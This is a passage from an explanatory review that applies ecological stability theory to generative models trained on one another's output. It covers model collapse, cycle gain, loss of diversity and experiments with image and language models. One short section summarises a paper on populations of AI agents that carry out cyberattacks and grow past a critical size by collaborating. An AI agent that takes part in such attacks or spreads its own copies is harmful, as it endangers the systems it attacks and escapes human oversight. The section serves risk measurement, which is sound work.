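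All this assumes that populations respond to one another continuously. Annual plants and many insects instead reproduce in separate generations, which is closer to how developers retrain models in rounds. Wang, Yang and Li (2025) analysed such communities in *Stability of complex communities*. A disturbance now dies out only if the spectral radius, the size of the largest eigenvalue of the matrix that carries one generation to the next, is below 1. An imaginary eigenvalue therefore matters as much as a real one, and predator–prey webs lose most of their advantage because each species responds to the other's population a generation earlier. In the example with s = 0.15, if self-regulation cancels a species' own deviation in exactly one step, the limit for predator–prey webs drops from about 3,370 species to about 165, while random webs become the most stable kind, with their limit unchanged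 at 444.

Self-regulation can also be too strong. A population returns to equilibrium if each step removes half of its deviation, but if each step removes two and a half times the deviation, the population overshoots and ends up further from equilibrium on the other side. Wang and colleagues found that strengthening self-regulation first stabilised communities and then destabilised them, including in simulations based on two communities of soil bacteria.

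### Losing stability and losing species

Allesina points out that May's criterion is hard to reconcile with the enormous diversity of natural communities. One possible explanation is that the criterion concerns whether a community returns to a particular equilibrium, whereas counting the species in a forest shows only which ones have survived.

May's calculation starts from a resting state in which every species is alive, which ecologists call a feasible state. Such a state may not exist. Suppose a plant would grow well alone but has seven rivals that don't compete with each other, and each cuts its growth rate by 15 percent. Together they cut it by 105 percent, so the plant dies out and the rivals settle into a stable state without it. The eight species have no feasible state, even though nothing has become unstable in May's sense.

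Hu, Amor and colleagues (2022) found in *Emergent phases of ecological diversity and dynamics mapped in microcosms* that real communities lose species in this way before they lose stability. They assembled bacterial communities in the laboratory and varied the number of species and the strength of their interactions. According to MIT News' *What drives ecosystems to instability?*, the communities had between 2 and 48 species, and the team strengthened the interactions by adding food. With more food, populations grow larger and change their surroundings more, for example by making them acidic, which affects their neighbours more.

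With few species or weak interactions, all the species coexisted at steady abundances. As the number of species or the strength of their interactions increased, some species died out while the rest remained steady. The abundances began to fluctuate persistently only after a further increase. Theory had predicted this order, so an observer who waits for fluctuations as a sign of trouble will already have missed extinctions.

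The fluctuating communities also had more species. *Collective dynamical regimes predict invasion success and impacts in microbial communities* (Hu, Barbier and colleagues, 2025) reports a later experiment with 17 communities, each started with 20 species in a nutrient-rich medium. After six days, each had between two and nine species left. The eight that were fluctuating had kept about twice as many species as those that had settled. In a nutrient-poor medium, where interactions were weak, every community settled.

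According to MIT News, the theory behind these experiments holds that only the strength of interactions matters, not whether they are predatory, competitive or cooperative. That appears to conflict with Allesina and Tang, but these experiments can't show which is right because the bacteria mostly competed. The team also added a few cells of every species each day to imitate migration, so a species that had nearly vanished could come back. This probably helped the fluctuations persist.

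A community's end state can also depend on its starting mixture of species. *Transition from global stability to multiple attractors in microcosms* describes about 100 bacterial communities, each started from various mixtures of the same species. Communities with few species and weak interactions had a single end state, but as the number of species and the strength of their interactions increased, several end states became possible, some steady and some fluctuating.

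Rohr, Bersier and Arditi (2025), in *Will a large complex model ecosystem be viable?*, argue that ecologists were wrong to assume that an unstable ecosystem cannot survive. May had shown that a disturbance would grow but not where it would lead, and computers of his day were too slow to simulate the outcome. Rohr and colleagues simulated 1,000 random communities at each of many sizes, from 10 species to at least 250, with 70 percent of the possible interactions present. They moved each community slightly away from its resting state and simulated what happened next. Communities with fewer than about 50 species returned to that state, but practically none of those with well over 50 did, as May's result implies.

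However, the unstable communities lost only some of their species and moved to another state. The number of surviving species kept rising with the number at the start, and the survivors helped one another more, on average, than the original species had. When Rohr and colleagues allowed only harmful interactions, no more than about 60 to 70 species survived, however many there were at the start. When they allowed only helpful interactions, about half of the unstable communities kept every species and the other half lost almost all of them.

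This is good evidence that May's criterion doesn't predict extinction, but some of the communities counted as "viable" are hardly the same communities, because their members have multiplied several hundredfold. Helpful interactions can make populations grow without limit in these equations, so Rohr and colleagues put a ceiling of 1,000 on every species, compared with an average resting abundance of about 1.6. Much of the result depends on this ceiling, which they assumed without modelling the shortage of food or space that would impose it.

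Another explanation for large communities comes from Utrecht. In May's random webs, a fixed share of all pairs interact, so each species acquires more partners as the community grows. Mooij, Baudena and colleagues (2024), in *Stable coexistence in indefinitely large systems of competing species*, instead limited how many rivals any species can have. They proved that if no species has more than d rivals, and each rivalry has the same strength τ, then all species coexist stably whenever

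τ < 0.618/d.

This condition does not depend on the number of species. If each species has at most ten rivals, a rivalry strength below about 0.06 is safe whether there are a hundred species or a million. If every species has exactly ten rivals, nearly all webs remain stable up to a strength of about 0.17. But if the most connected species has more and more rivals as the community grows, at least one species must eventually die out, however weak the rivalry.

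Utrecht University's *Why do large ecosystems stay stable?* presents this as helping to explain how rainforests endure, and sums up the condition as no species becoming too dominant. The theorem is narrower, because it limits each species' links, not its abundance, and covers only competition in which both rivals harm each other equally. Mooij and colleagues leave open the questions of one-way effects and mixtures of competition and mutual help. They do cite evidence that plants of different species in tropical forests often have almost no effect on one another, which matches the sparse web their proof requires.

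### Ecological indicators for AI

*The Ecology of AI Risk* (Geist, Meyer and colleagues, 2026) proposes measuring the risk from applications of AI with indicators taken from theoretical ecology. It illustrates the method by deriving three indicators from models of populations and ecosystems, then discusses the limitations of the analysis and what it could contribute to AI policy.

May's criterion shows how hard it can be to get the data an indicator requires. Applying it requires the number of members, the share of pairs that interact, the typical strength of an interaction (s) and the strength of self-regulation. For AI, the first two are partly available. The web that Adhikesaven and colleagues traced has about 3.6 incoming links per member. If self-regulation were 1, May's threshold would be s = 1/√3.6, or about 0.53. But s is unknown, because a record that Qwen models graded another model's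 answers doesn't show how much that model changed as a result. The web also includes datasets as well as models.

*Ecology of AI Agents* (2026) derives a different threshold, for AI agents that carry out cyberattacks. Successful attacks bring in resources that add agents, while defences remove agents. If each agent works alone, additions and losses are both proportional to the number of agents, so the population grows only if the individual agent is capable enough, whatever the population's size. If agents collaborate, their chance of success rises with their number. There is then a critical population size, below which the population shrinks and above which it grows, even if no individual agent improves. Ecologists call this pattern the Allee effect and see it in animals that hunt or breed in groups.

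Estimating the critical size would require measuring how success depends on the number of agents, how many agents each success can support, and how quickly defenders remove agents. *Ecology of AI Agents* proposes measuring these quantities while gradually deploying larger populations. It uses a toy model of how cyber capability rises with the number of agents, so the threshold is a reason to make these measurements but cannot replace them. The paper also concerns running copies of a model rather than models that shape one another's training.

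### What May's result would require of AI models

May's result could at most predict that a population of models would stop returning to its resting state after a small disturbance, not that models would disappear or that their output would turn to gibberish. Even that prediction would require the following to be true.

1. The population has a resting state in which all its members remain in use. The members would have to be lines of models that developers keep retraining, such as Llama or Qwen, because a single released model has fixed weights and cannot return to anything.

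2. The feeding links form loops. If older models influence newer ones and nothing flows back, the community matrix has zeros everywhere on one side of its diagonal. Its eigenvalues are then simply the diagonal entries, and the population is stable at any size. A loop exists if, for example, Qwen's output shapes Llama's next version and Llama's output shapes Qwen's.

3. Each line would recover from a disturbance if it were alone. Fresh human data can play the part of self-regulation, as they did in the earlier example of estimating a mean. Since retraining happens in rounds, the relevant test is whether the spectral radius is below 1.

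4. The effects of different models on one another are independent and as likely to push one way as the other. Models that learned from the same web pages may well share errors and push in the same direction. Their effects would then add up as they do in a web of mutual help, and May's formula would put the limit too high.

5. A typical effect stays equally strong as more models join. This is doubtful when models train on one another, since a training set is a mixture and each new source tends to reduce the share of the others.

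6. The number of models that influence each one grows with the population. If developers always rely on a handful of teachers, SC stays constant, and adding more models does not bring the population any closer to May's threshold.

7. Developers keep to the same training methods while a disturbance runs its course. In May's terms, a remedy such as Anthropic's for the Jones Foods transcripts replaces the matrix with a different one.

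## Many models trained on one another

Wei and colleagues analyse a population that meets several of these requirements. Each line of models has its own supply of real data, and the links through which models train on one another's outputs can form loops of any shape. Their test for local stability resembles May's, but adding more models has a quite different effect.

### The retraining rule

In each round, every model generates synthetic data. A developer then retrains model i on its own real data together with synthetic data from the previous round. The synthetic weight λᵢ is model i's ratio of synthetic to real data, so synthetic data make up a share λᵢ/(1 + λᵢ) of the mixture. The interaction graph W records where they come from: its entry wᵢⱼ is the fraction of model i's synthetic data that model j produced. Retraining looks for the weights that maximise

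(average log-probability of real data) + λᵢ Σⱼ wᵢⱼ (average log-probability of model j's output).

The fractions in each row of W add up to 1. A model may also train on its own output, and if every model trains only on its own, the network becomes a set of separate single-model loops.

Suppose two models each estimate one number. The first model's real data average 1, the second's average −1, and each model trains on equal amounts of its own data and the other's output. Each new estimate is then halfway between the average of the model's own data and the other model's last estimate. The models settle at 1/3 and −1/3, instead of staying at 1 and −1 as they would alone. This state is stable because any small deviation halves in each round, but neither model matches its own data. If both had the same real data and could fit them equally well, they would settle where each would alone.

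How strongly a model passes on a disturbance depends on its local amplification factor,

βᵢ = λᵢMᵢ / (αᵢ + λᵢ(αᵢ − Lᵢεᵢ)).

Mᵢ measures how strongly a small change in the most influential of model i's source models shifts model i's fit. The denominator measures how firmly the training data hold model i's weights in place. αᵢ is the sharpness of the fit to real data, as in the single-model theorem. Synthetic data also hold the weights in place, but less firmly the further they are from the real data. εᵢ is that distance, and Lᵢ measures how much it weakens the hold.

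For the two estimates above, M = α and L = 0, so β is λ/(1 + λ), or 1/2. Other models can have a β above 1. For example, with λ = 1, α = 1 and M = 1.8, β is 0.9 if the synthetic data match the real data, but 1.06 if Lε is 0.3.

Multiplying each row i of W by βᵢ gives a matrix D. Its entry βᵢwᵢⱼ is an upper limit on how strongly a disturbance in model j affects model i one round later. Wei and colleagues prove that a resting state is locally stable if the spectral radius of D is below 1 and αᵢ exceeds Lᵢεᵢ for every model.

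This condition guarantees stability, but a population that fails it may still be stable, because D contains upper limits and does not account for effects in opposite directions cancelling out. To see how conservative the test is, Wei and colleagues applied it to four very simple models whose exact behaviour they could calculate. Changes in one model's output affected any model trained on it 1.8 times as much as changes in the others' output did. The table gives the largest synthetic share at which the population is stable.

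| Feeding links | Limit according to the test | Exact limit |
|---|---|---|
| Each model trains only on its own output | 0.556 | 0.556 |
| Ring with weak links | 0.714 | 0.825 |
| Ring with strong links | 0.742 | 0.860 |
| Every model trains on all four equally | 0.556 | 0.833 |

In the last row, each model receives a mixture whose average sensitivity is (1 + 1 + 1 + 1.8)/4 = 1.2, so the exact limit is 1/1.2. The test gives 1/1.8 because it treats every link as if it had the highest sensitivity.

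Linking the models made this population more stable, because the sensitive model now trained mostly on steadier ones. The other three became slightly less stable. At a synthetic share of one half, a disturbance in an isolated model shrinks each round to 90 percent of its size if the model is the sensitive one, and to 50 percent if it is one of the other three. When all four train on one another equally, a disturbance in the population as a whole shrinks to 60 percent of its size each round.

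### Cycle gain

A disturbance can keep growing only if it returns to the model where it started. Take three models in a ring, each of which gets all its synthetic data from the one before, so every link has w = 1. If their amplification factors are 1.5, 0.8 and 0.7, the product is 0.84. After three rounds of retraining, a disturbance has travelled once around the ring and returns at no more than 84 percent of its original size. The ring passes the test even though one of its models amplifies disturbances by 50 percent. If that model's factor rises to 2.0, the product is 1.12 and the ring fails the test, because the disturbance could return 12 percent larger each time.

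To compare cycles of different lengths, Wei and colleagues define the cycle gain as the average factor per step, here the cube root of the product. The two rings have gains of 0.94 and 1.04. A longer cycle is not more dangerous in itself, since if every step has a factor of 0.9, the gain is 0.9 for three models or thirty.

In a single ring, the cycle gain equals the spectral radius of D. In a network with many cycles, the largest gain is a lower limit on the spectral radius, because a disturbance can return by several routes at once. When the four simple models all train on one another and half their data are synthetic, no cycle has a gain above 0.225, yet the spectral radius of D is 0.900. One strong cycle is therefore enough to make a population fail the test, but checking each cycle separately can't show that the population passes. Wei and colleagues suggest weakening the cycles with the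 highest gains, or giving extra real data to the models with the highest amplification factors.

### Why more models need not mean less stability

May's result requires the typical effect of one model on another to stay equally strong as more models are added. A model trains on a limited amount of data, so a developer who goes from using synthetic data from three models to using it from thirty takes, on average, a tenth as much from each.

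This limit follows from the fact that each row of W adds up to 1. If all models have the same amplification factor β, every row of D adds up to β, and the spectral radius is exactly β, regardless of how many models there are or how they are linked. If the factors differ, the spectral radius lies between the smallest and the largest, so a population in which every factor is below 1 passes the test at any size.

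The test adds up the sizes of the models' effects on one another, so it also covers the case in which models share errors and push one another in the same direction. If the effects had independent random signs, as May assumed, they would partly cancel. With n equal sources per model, the spectral radius would be about β/√n, so nine sources and a β of 0.9 would give only 0.3. More feeding links would then make the population more stable, the reverse of May's result.

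But adding models can still raise β itself. Mᵢ and εᵢ both depend on the most extreme source, so a new source can raise them but never lower them. And if more models add text to the web, the synthetic weight λ rises unless the supply of real data keeps up. The theorem also assumes that a resting state exists, that disturbances are small, and that the real data and the links stay the same from round to round, although new models joining the training pool would change the links. It also assumes unlimited samples, which removes the random drift that caused most of the damage in the single-model loop.

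Wu, Zhou and Su (2026) restore the sampling error in *When Does Model Collapse Occur in Structured Interactive Learning?* They define collapse as a model's error growing without limit relative to that of a model trained on equally many real examples. Under their assumptions, the feeding links alone determine which models collapse. A stable source is either a supply of real data or a model that nobody retrains. A model collapses if any of its data come, directly or through other models, from a model that no stable source reaches.

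If three models train only on one another, and a fourth trains on real data and the output of one of the three, all four collapse, even if 99 percent of the fourth model's training data is real. In another of Wu and colleagues' examples, a fixed model teaches four others, directly and through one another, and none of the five collapses. If a developer then adds a single link, by starting to retrain the teacher on the output of a student that learns only from the teacher, all five collapse, including one that also receives real data.

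Wei and colleagues' networks avoid this because every model trains on real data in every round. The condition also doesn't indicate how quickly error builds up. In the earlier regression example, each round of training a model only on its own latest output adds as much squared error as one fresh fit. A second model that takes 1 percent of its data from the first inherits only 0.01², or one ten-thousandth, of that error, so the inherited error would take about 10,000 rounds to match the ordinary error of a fresh fit. Over the number of generations that developers are likely to train, the share of data a model takes from a contaminated source may matter more than whether it uses that source at all.

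Developers also select the data they pass on. In *When and How Human Curation Backfires*, Zhang, Wei and Zhang (2026) analyse two models that train on real data, each other's output and outputs that people preferred. The pair still converges if both models have enough real data. Earlier work had found that more human selection brings a single model's output closer to what people want, but with two models it can move the output further away.

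To see how, imagine that people choose a text model's captions for clarity, and that the captions they choose happen to be one unit clearer but two units less detailed. An image model trains on the captions and its pictures feed back into the text model, so that each unit of detail adds 0.8 units of clarity and each unit of clarity adds 0.8 units of detail. At rest,

clarity = 1 + 0.8 × detail, and detail = −2 + 0.8 × clarity.

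The solution is a clarity of −1.67, so selecting for clarity has made the captions less clear. The feedback is weak enough for the pair to settle there. Zhang and colleagues give a numerical example with the same reversal, but its links are so strong that retraining would move the models away from the resting state. Their larger simulation is better evidence. In it, more selection of the first model's data also improved the second model when the two were weakly linked, but made it worse when the link was strong. A stability test detects none of this because it checks only whether the models return to their resting state, not whether that state is desirable.

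### How much difference between models survives

The two estimates that moved from 1 and −1 to 1/3 and −1/3 ended up closer together. The same averaging reduces system diversity in larger networks. Wei and colleagues describe each model by the average features of its output and measure diversity as the variance of these averages across the population. If every link is equally strong in both directions, all models have the same synthetic weight λ, and each model fits its training mixture perfectly, then

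variance between outputs ≤ (variance between the real datasets) / (1 + λμ₂)².

The number μ₂, called the algebraic connectivity, is 0 if the network consists of separate parts and is small if only weak links join them.

For four models that each take equal amounts of synthetic data from the other three, μ₂ is 4/3. With a synthetic weight of 1, they keep at most 1/(7/3)² = 9/49, or about 18 percent, of the original variance. To check this, suppose one model's real data lie a distance d above the group's average and its output lies a distance x above it. The deviations of all four outputs add up to zero, so the other three average −x/3. Half of the model's training data is at d and half at −x/3, so x = (d − x/3)/2, which gives x = 3d/7. Squaring 3/7 gives 9/49. With nine units of synthetic data per unit of real data, less than 1 percent of the variance would remain.

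Weakly linked groups of models keep far more of the variance between them. Suppose the four models form two pairs, and each model takes 90 percent of its synthetic data from its partner and 5 percent from each model in the other pair. With the same synthetic weight of 1, differences between the pairs keep 69 percent of their variance, while differences between partners keep only 12 percent. A population could therefore stay diverse as a whole while the models within each group became nearly interchangeable. Language, licences or national borders might separate such groups.

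The remaining diversity does not fade with further rounds, because each model receives its own real data in every round. But it depends on differences between the real datasets, and there would be no diversity to preserve if they were all identical. Many developers draw on Common Crawl, so their datasets are likely to overlap.

The formula also leaves out the models' errors, which the general version of the bound includes. Since models can err in different ways, errors can increase the measured diversity, and a population of failing models may look more diverse than one of good models.

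### Experiments with image models

Wei and colleagues tested these predictions on CIFAR-10, a set of 60,000 small photographs in ten classes, such as cats, ships and trucks. They used two diffusion models, which turn random noise into an image by removing the noise step by step, and two flow-matching models, which learn a smooth path from noise to image. In each round, every model generated 10,000 images, and the team fine-tuned it on a mixture of 10,000 real and synthetic images. They scored image quality by FID, which measures how far the features of generated images are from those of real ones, so lower is better.

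One study compared four graphs. In the first, each model trained only on its own output. Two others shared a pattern of links between models but differed in the strengths of those links, and the fourth had shorter cycles. To test stability, the study gave all four models the full dataset.

A higher synthetic share worsened the scores in every graph, although some models were more sensitive than others. The scores changed differently in the two graphs that shared a pattern of links, so the pattern alone does not determine the outcome. The spectral norm of W, which measures the most that the links can amplify a disturbance in one step, does not determine it either, because two graphs with the same norm also gave different results. These findings fit a criterion that combines the links with their strengths and the properties of each model. However, Wei and colleagues do not report amplification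 factors for the image generators, so the experiment can't show whether instability begins where the theorem predicts.

The effect of short cycles was inconsistent. On CIFAR-10, image quality deteriorated less in the graph with shorter cycles than in the one with strong links, as long as the models also had real data. In a test on artificial data, made up of points in eight clusters arranged in a circle, short cycles could speed up the deterioration. Wei and colleagues conclude that the deterioration depends on which models take part in the strongest cycles. The test on artificial data supports this. One of its four models, a generative adversarial network (two networks trained against each other), was less stable than the rest. When it was directly in a strong cycle, all four models got worse and their results varied more. In a similar graph where it was less involved, the damage was smaller.

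To test diversity, the team gave the four image generators different real data. One had all ten classes, another only cats and deer, another only dogs and frogs, and the last only horses, ships and trucks. When the models were linked, diversity generally fell as the synthetic share rose, and it fell faster with stronger links. It did not fall when each model trained only on its own output. In theory, isolated models stay different, but in this test their measured diversity came mainly from deteriorating in different ways.

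It is unclear why diversity fell more slowly in the graph with shorter cycles than in the two with a shared pattern. The main text attributes this to the graph having fewer links, but an appendix describes the same graph as fully connected, in which case theory would predict the fastest loss. The image experiments also took too much compute to repeat many times, whereas the results on artificial data are averages of three runs.

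### Gains from unfamiliar data

Averaging reduces differences between models, but it can also pass on knowledge that some of them lack. Vu and colleagues studied this with a shared pool of outputs, which represented a web that all developers scrape. They fine-tuned one copy of OPT-350m, a larger version of the model in the Wikipedia experiment, on science questions, another on grade-school mathematics questions and a third on grade-school science questions. Over 15 generations, the models added their outputs to the pool, and each new version trained on 12,500 examples drawn from its own questions, a collection of books and the pool.

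Without the pool, models did poorly on tasks outside their own training. On one such task, a model had a loss of about 3 (a perplexity of about 20), compared with about 2 (a perplexity of about 7) for the model that had trained on it. Once the models also trained on the pool, the first model's loss fell to about 2 as well. The two science models also benefited from each other's subject, which overlapped with their own.

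A linear model explains the gain. Suppose one developer has data only on how rainfall affects crops and another only on how temperature does. Neither can estimate the other's effect from its own data, but each model's output carries information about the effect it has learned. If both developers train on the shared pool as well as their own data, both models can eventually learn both effects without either developer sharing its original data. In Vu and colleagues' calculations, a small or moderate share of synthetic data brought the models closer to what they could have achieved with everybody's real data. The gain was larger when the private datasets differed more. With synthetic data alone, the error kept growing, as in a single-model loop.

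The drawback was that the models' performance became more alike. When half of the training data came from the pool, all the models had nearly the same loss on each task. Vu and colleagues call this homogenisation, but models with similar losses can still give different answers, and much of the convergence came from models improving on tasks they had been worse at. The models did lose their specialisation, so a user who asked several of them the same question would have had less reason to expect one to know something the others didn't.

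The experiment may overstate what models can learn from one another's writing. The models generated text by completing prompts from the original question sets, so the pool probably contained some human-written questions along with the synthetic answers. All models also contributed equally to the pool. If one company's model produced most of the text on the web, it would learn little new from its competitors, and its training would be close to that of a model trained only on its own output.

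### A text model and an image model

Models can also feed on one another's output when they do different jobs. *Convergence Dynamics and Stabilization Strategies of Co-Evolving Generative Models* (Gao and Li, 2025) analyses a text model that suggests hashtags and an image model that makes a picture for each. The text model is a list of texts with a probability for each, and the image model has one bell curve of possible images per text. To update the text model, the procedure samples texts and generates an image for each. For each image, it then calculates the probability that each text was the source, and it averages these probabilities over the images. To update the image model, it refits each bell curve to images the model has just generated.

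Freezing one model does not keep the other from losing diversity. If the image model stays fixed, the text model eventually suggests only one text, unless all texts lead to the same images. If the text model stays fixed, the images for each text become ever more alike. This is compatible with Wu and colleagues' result that a model nobody retrains is a stable source, because such a source stabilizes only the properties that its output carries. The frozen image model's output shows what each text looks like but not how often each text should appear, so it can't correct the text model's drift.

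The text model collapses faster when both models update. At first, the images for different texts overlap, so an image of a beach might have come from "holiday" or "summer", and both texts keep some probability. As the images for each text become more alike, the overlap shrinks until each image could have come from only one text. The update then simply counts the texts in the sample, which is the Wright–Fisher model again. This limits how fast the text model can collapse. Its expected diversity, measured as the chance that two random draws give different texts, can fall by at most a fraction 1/N per update, where N is the sample size. With 1,000 samples, halving it takes at least about 690 updates.

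The text model in turn affects which images lose their variety. A rare text receives few images in each round, so the sampling error in its bell curve is larger. For images described by d numbers, Gao and Li find that the spread of images for a text with probability p shrinks in each round by a factor of about

1 − (d + 1) / (8(N + 1)p).

With d = 2 and N = 1,000, the images for a text with a probability of 0.34 keep about 33 percent of their spread after 1,000 rounds, while those for a text with a probability of 0.06 keep 0.2 percent. As the text model concentrates on a few texts, the others become rarer and their images lose variety even faster. Gao and Li call this a Matthew effect, in which the rich get richer and the poor get poorer.

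Outside material prevents complete collapse. In a simulation with a single text, adding one image from the original distribution to every 1,000 generated ones kept the images from becoming identical, and adding more kept the output closer to the original. A single outside data point had a similar effect in Jangjoo and colleagues' analysis.

New texts also keep the text model from losing all its diversity, but the guaranteed amount can be small. If a new text arrives in 5 percent of rounds and receives 1 percent of the probability, the theorem guarantees a long-run diversity of only about 0.02. A model that suggests one text 99 percent of the time would meet that guarantee. The simulations are also tiny, starting with five texts and describing each image by two numbers. They show how two models can speed up each other's loss of diversity, but the rates depend on a closed loop in which each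 model's new output replaces the old.

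## One large model or many different ones

Vu and colleagues' models gained from a shared pool because each had learned something the others lacked. A developer with a fixed stock of human text might therefore get better results by dividing it among several models, which then learn from one another, than by training one model on all of it. Hodel and West (2025, revised March 2026) tested this in *Epistemic diversity across language models mitigates knowledge collapse* and concluded that dividing the text works better in the long run. "Knowledge collapse" means a narrowing to a few dominant and possibly wrong ideas, but the experiment measured perplexity on human text, so "collapse" here means a rise in that perplexity.

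### Splitting one dataset

Hodel and West took about 0.8 million tokens of wikitext2, the Wikipedia articles from Shumailov and colleagues' experiment, and divided them at random into 1, 2, 4 or 16 equal parts. They fine-tuned one copy of OPT-125m on each part, so with 16 models, each trained on only about 50,000 tokens. Each model then generated a continuation for every block of text in its own part. The team pooled and shuffled the continuations, then divided them equally among the models for the next round. The prompts stayed the same over ten rounds, and each model started each new round from its previous weights. The team repeated the experiment with GPT-2, an OpenAI model of almost the same size.

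To measure system diversity, they borrowed Hill–Shannon diversity from ecology. If species i makes up a share wᵢ of a community, then

D = exp(−Σᵢ wᵢ ln wᵢ).

D is an effective number of species. Four species with shares of 70, 10, 10 and 10 percent have a D of about 2.6, because one dominates. In Hodel and West's groups, each of the M models has a share of 1/M, so the negated sum is ln M and D = M.

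The formula depends only on the species' shares. Sixteen exact copies of a model would also score 16 if each counted as a separate species, so D = M reflects how the team divided the text, not how different the models became.

Ecologists measure diversity with a family of measures called Hill numbers, which differ in how much weight they give to rare species. They agree when all species are equally common, but otherwise they can move in opposite directions. Srivastava (2026), in *Richness Is Not Evenness*, fine-tuned GPT-2 on its own output for nine generations and treated words as species. In samples of 13,000 words, the number of different words fell by 24 percent, while a Hill number that mainly reflects common words rose by a factor of about 1.9.

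### How many models did best

Hodel and West ranked the groups by perplexity averaged over all models and all rounds so far. On this measure, a single model was best for up to three rounds with OPT-125m and up to two with GPT-2. Over ten rounds, groups of four models were best in both families. When they extended the OPT-125m runs to twenty rounds, the best group size rose above four.

The average includes earlier rounds, so it still reflects the single model's early lead. When each round is scored separately, the single model led only in the first, when it trained entirely on human text. Its perplexity then rose quickly. The group of sixteen started badly because each member had seen so little text, but it improved over the rounds.

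With OPT-350m, the best number of models over ten rounds was sixteen, the most the experiment tested, so the true optimum could be higher. OPT-350m, the larger model, deteriorated more than GPT-2 when it trained alone but did better as one of sixteen. The amount of text had a less consistent effect than model size. More text raised the best number of models for OPT-350m over periods shorter than eight rounds but lowered it for GPT-2. Hodel and West's claim that diversity must increase as datasets grow is therefore less well supported than their claim about model size.

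Replacing 10 percent of the synthetic data with original Wikipedia text in every round barely changed the best number of models. The real text helped the single model most, which narrowed but did not close the gap between the groups. The best number also stayed much the same when random sampling at several temperatures replaced the beam search used in the main runs.

### Why a mixed pool might help

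Hodel and West's explanation is that data help a model only if they are closer to the truth than the model already is. They define

δ = (distance from training data to real text) − (distance from model to real text),

where distance is roughly how far one would have to move probability to turn one distribution into the other. Training helps when δ is well below zero and harms when it is well above. If a batch of text lies at a distance of 3, it improves a model at a distance of 5 and damages one at a distance of 2.

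A lone model trains only on its own output, which repeats what it has learned and adds errors. In a group of sixteen, each model starts with a sixteenth of the text, so the pool contains much that any one model has not yet learned. Splitting also limits the damage once δ rises above zero, because each model then trains on less of the harmful text.

A single distance doesn't capture the direction of errors, as Hodel and West acknowledge. Suppose the right answer is 0, one model always answers 1 and another always answers −1. Their pooled answers are as far from the truth as either model's, so δ is zero, but a model that learned the average of the pool would be exactly right. The explanation is a hypothesis, and the measured optimum doesn't depend on it.

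A reduction in random drift, the main cause of collapse in the bell-curve loop, can't explain the benefit. If a pool of 1,600 values is split evenly among sixteen models and each estimates the mean from its 100 values, the average of their estimates is the mean of the whole pool, so it drifts exactly as fast as one estimate based on all 1,600 values. Each model also has extra error from its small sample, so splitting would make matters worse if drift were the only problem. The benefit more likely comes from correcting the systematic errors models make when they fit and generate text.

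### Less text or more diversity?

Splitting the data among more models also gives each model less text to train on. Hodel and West ran several further comparisons to separate the effect of group size from the effect of less text.

| Comparison | What differs | Result |
|---|---|---|
| One model trained on its own output, with more or less text | Amount of text | Similar perplexity |
| One model or two identical ones, each given all the text | Number of models | The second model did not prevent collapse |
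| Two models given the same half or different halves | Whether the halves differ | Different halves did better throughout |
| Two models of one family, or OPT-125m with GPT-2 | Pre-training | The mixed pair did better throughout |

These results make it unlikely that the smaller amount of text explains everything. But the pair with different halves had been trained on twice as much human text between them, and GPT-2 had already been pre-trained on other text. Both comparisons show that a model gains from a partner trained on different text. They are weaker evidence for splitting a dataset between models when one model could be trained on all of it, and neither involved more than two models.

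Some of the single model's decline may be due to overfitting, in which a model learns details of its training examples that don't hold elsewhere, rather than to synthetic data. When Hodel and West retrained OPT-125m on the same human text every round, its performance on unseen text fell about as much as when it was trained on its own output. GPT-2, however, did worse when trained on its own output. They conclude that overfitting is an important contributor but not the whole explanation. The single model is probably more prone to overfitting than the members of a group, because it trains on continuations of the same prompts every round, while they train on continuations of one another's prompts.

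Hodel and West also trained fresh copies of OPT-125m on either the output of the single model or the pooled output of the sixteen. The copies reached similar perplexities, so the pooled output was no better for them, although it was better for the models that had produced it. Hodel and West take this as support for their hypothesis, because it means the value of data depends on which model is trained on it. It also limits what the pool's advantage implies for developers who train each new base model from scratch.

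Splitting the training data no longer hurt early performance when each model had its own kind of text. Hodel and West trained one model on Wikipedia articles and another on the Penn Treebank, a different collection of English text, and tested each on its own collection. From the first round, the two did better than a single model trained and tested on both. Models specialised in this way are also more likely in practice than sixteen models trained on random slices of an encyclopedia.

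### How long the differences last

After the first round, every model in a group draws its training text at random from the same pool, so only what it retains from earlier rounds keeps it different from the others. If each round moved a model a fifth of the way towards the group's average, about 11 percent of its original difference would remain after ten rounds and 1 percent after twenty. Linked models can stay different indefinitely if each keeps receiving different real data, as the two estimates that settled at 1/3 and −1/3 did. Hodel and West's models did not. Even in the runs with 10 percent real text, all of that text came from the same collection.

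The benefit should therefore fade once the models have learned what the others knew. Hodel and West report some narrowing of the differences between models in a group, whose perplexities on individual passages varied less in the last round than in the first. The best number of models was still rising at twenty rounds, but it was judged by an average that includes all the earlier rounds, which would be slow to show the benefit fading.

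Whether models converge can also depend on how convergence is measured. In *A Dominant Supplier Slows Recursive Drift More Than It Steers It*, Liu and Han (2026) had eight models from six organisations, with 1 to 3 billion weights each, write into a shared pool for five generations. They then compared the models using two encoders, which are models that turn texts into points so that similar texts lie close together. The average distance between the eight models fell by about four fifths with one encoder but hardly changed with the other. With both encoders, all eight models drifted in much the same direction.

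### When one model writes most of the pool

Liu and Han also varied how much of the pool came from Microsoft's Phi-2, from an equal eighth to 90 percent. By the Hill–Shannon formula, this reduced the effective number of suppliers from 8 to about 1.7. The models deteriorated more slowly with Phi-2 at 90 percent, so concentration does not always speed up collapse. They followed the same path as the equal-share group, but after five generations they had only reached the point that group reached after about two and a half. Deterioration was delayed by about one generation with Phi-2 at half the pool, and was not delayed with Qwen3-1.7B at half.

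As they changed, the models used fewer common words such as "the" and "of", and their text became harder to predict. In the equal-share group, the rate of common words fell from 211 to 78 per thousand. Settings that penalised repetition caused this fall. Without them, the models used more common words and began to repeat themselves, but giving Phi-2 a half share still slowed the change. When Phi-2 wrote most of the pool, it changed little, which probably slowed change in the others. The others came no closer to its way of writing than they did with equal shares.

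Liu and Han's result doesn't contradict Hodel and West's finding, because Hodel and West concentrated the text by using fewer models, while Liu and Han kept eight and trained all of them on the whole pool. Liu and Han also restarted every model from its base weights in each generation, which restored the differences from pre-training. Their result does show that one can't predict how fast models deteriorate from the effective number of suppliers without also knowing which model dominates.

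A shared pool can even spread a failure. *Break Step* (Liu and Han, 2026) traced one fast form of collapse to software that reused the same random numbers for every text in every generation, so the same phrases kept being chosen. When three models shared a pool, two collapsed and the pool collapsed with them. Giving each text its own random numbers prevented the collapse, which mixing three models had not done, and at least 99.9 percent of the four-word sequences in every model's output were then unique. The comparison rests on one run per setting.

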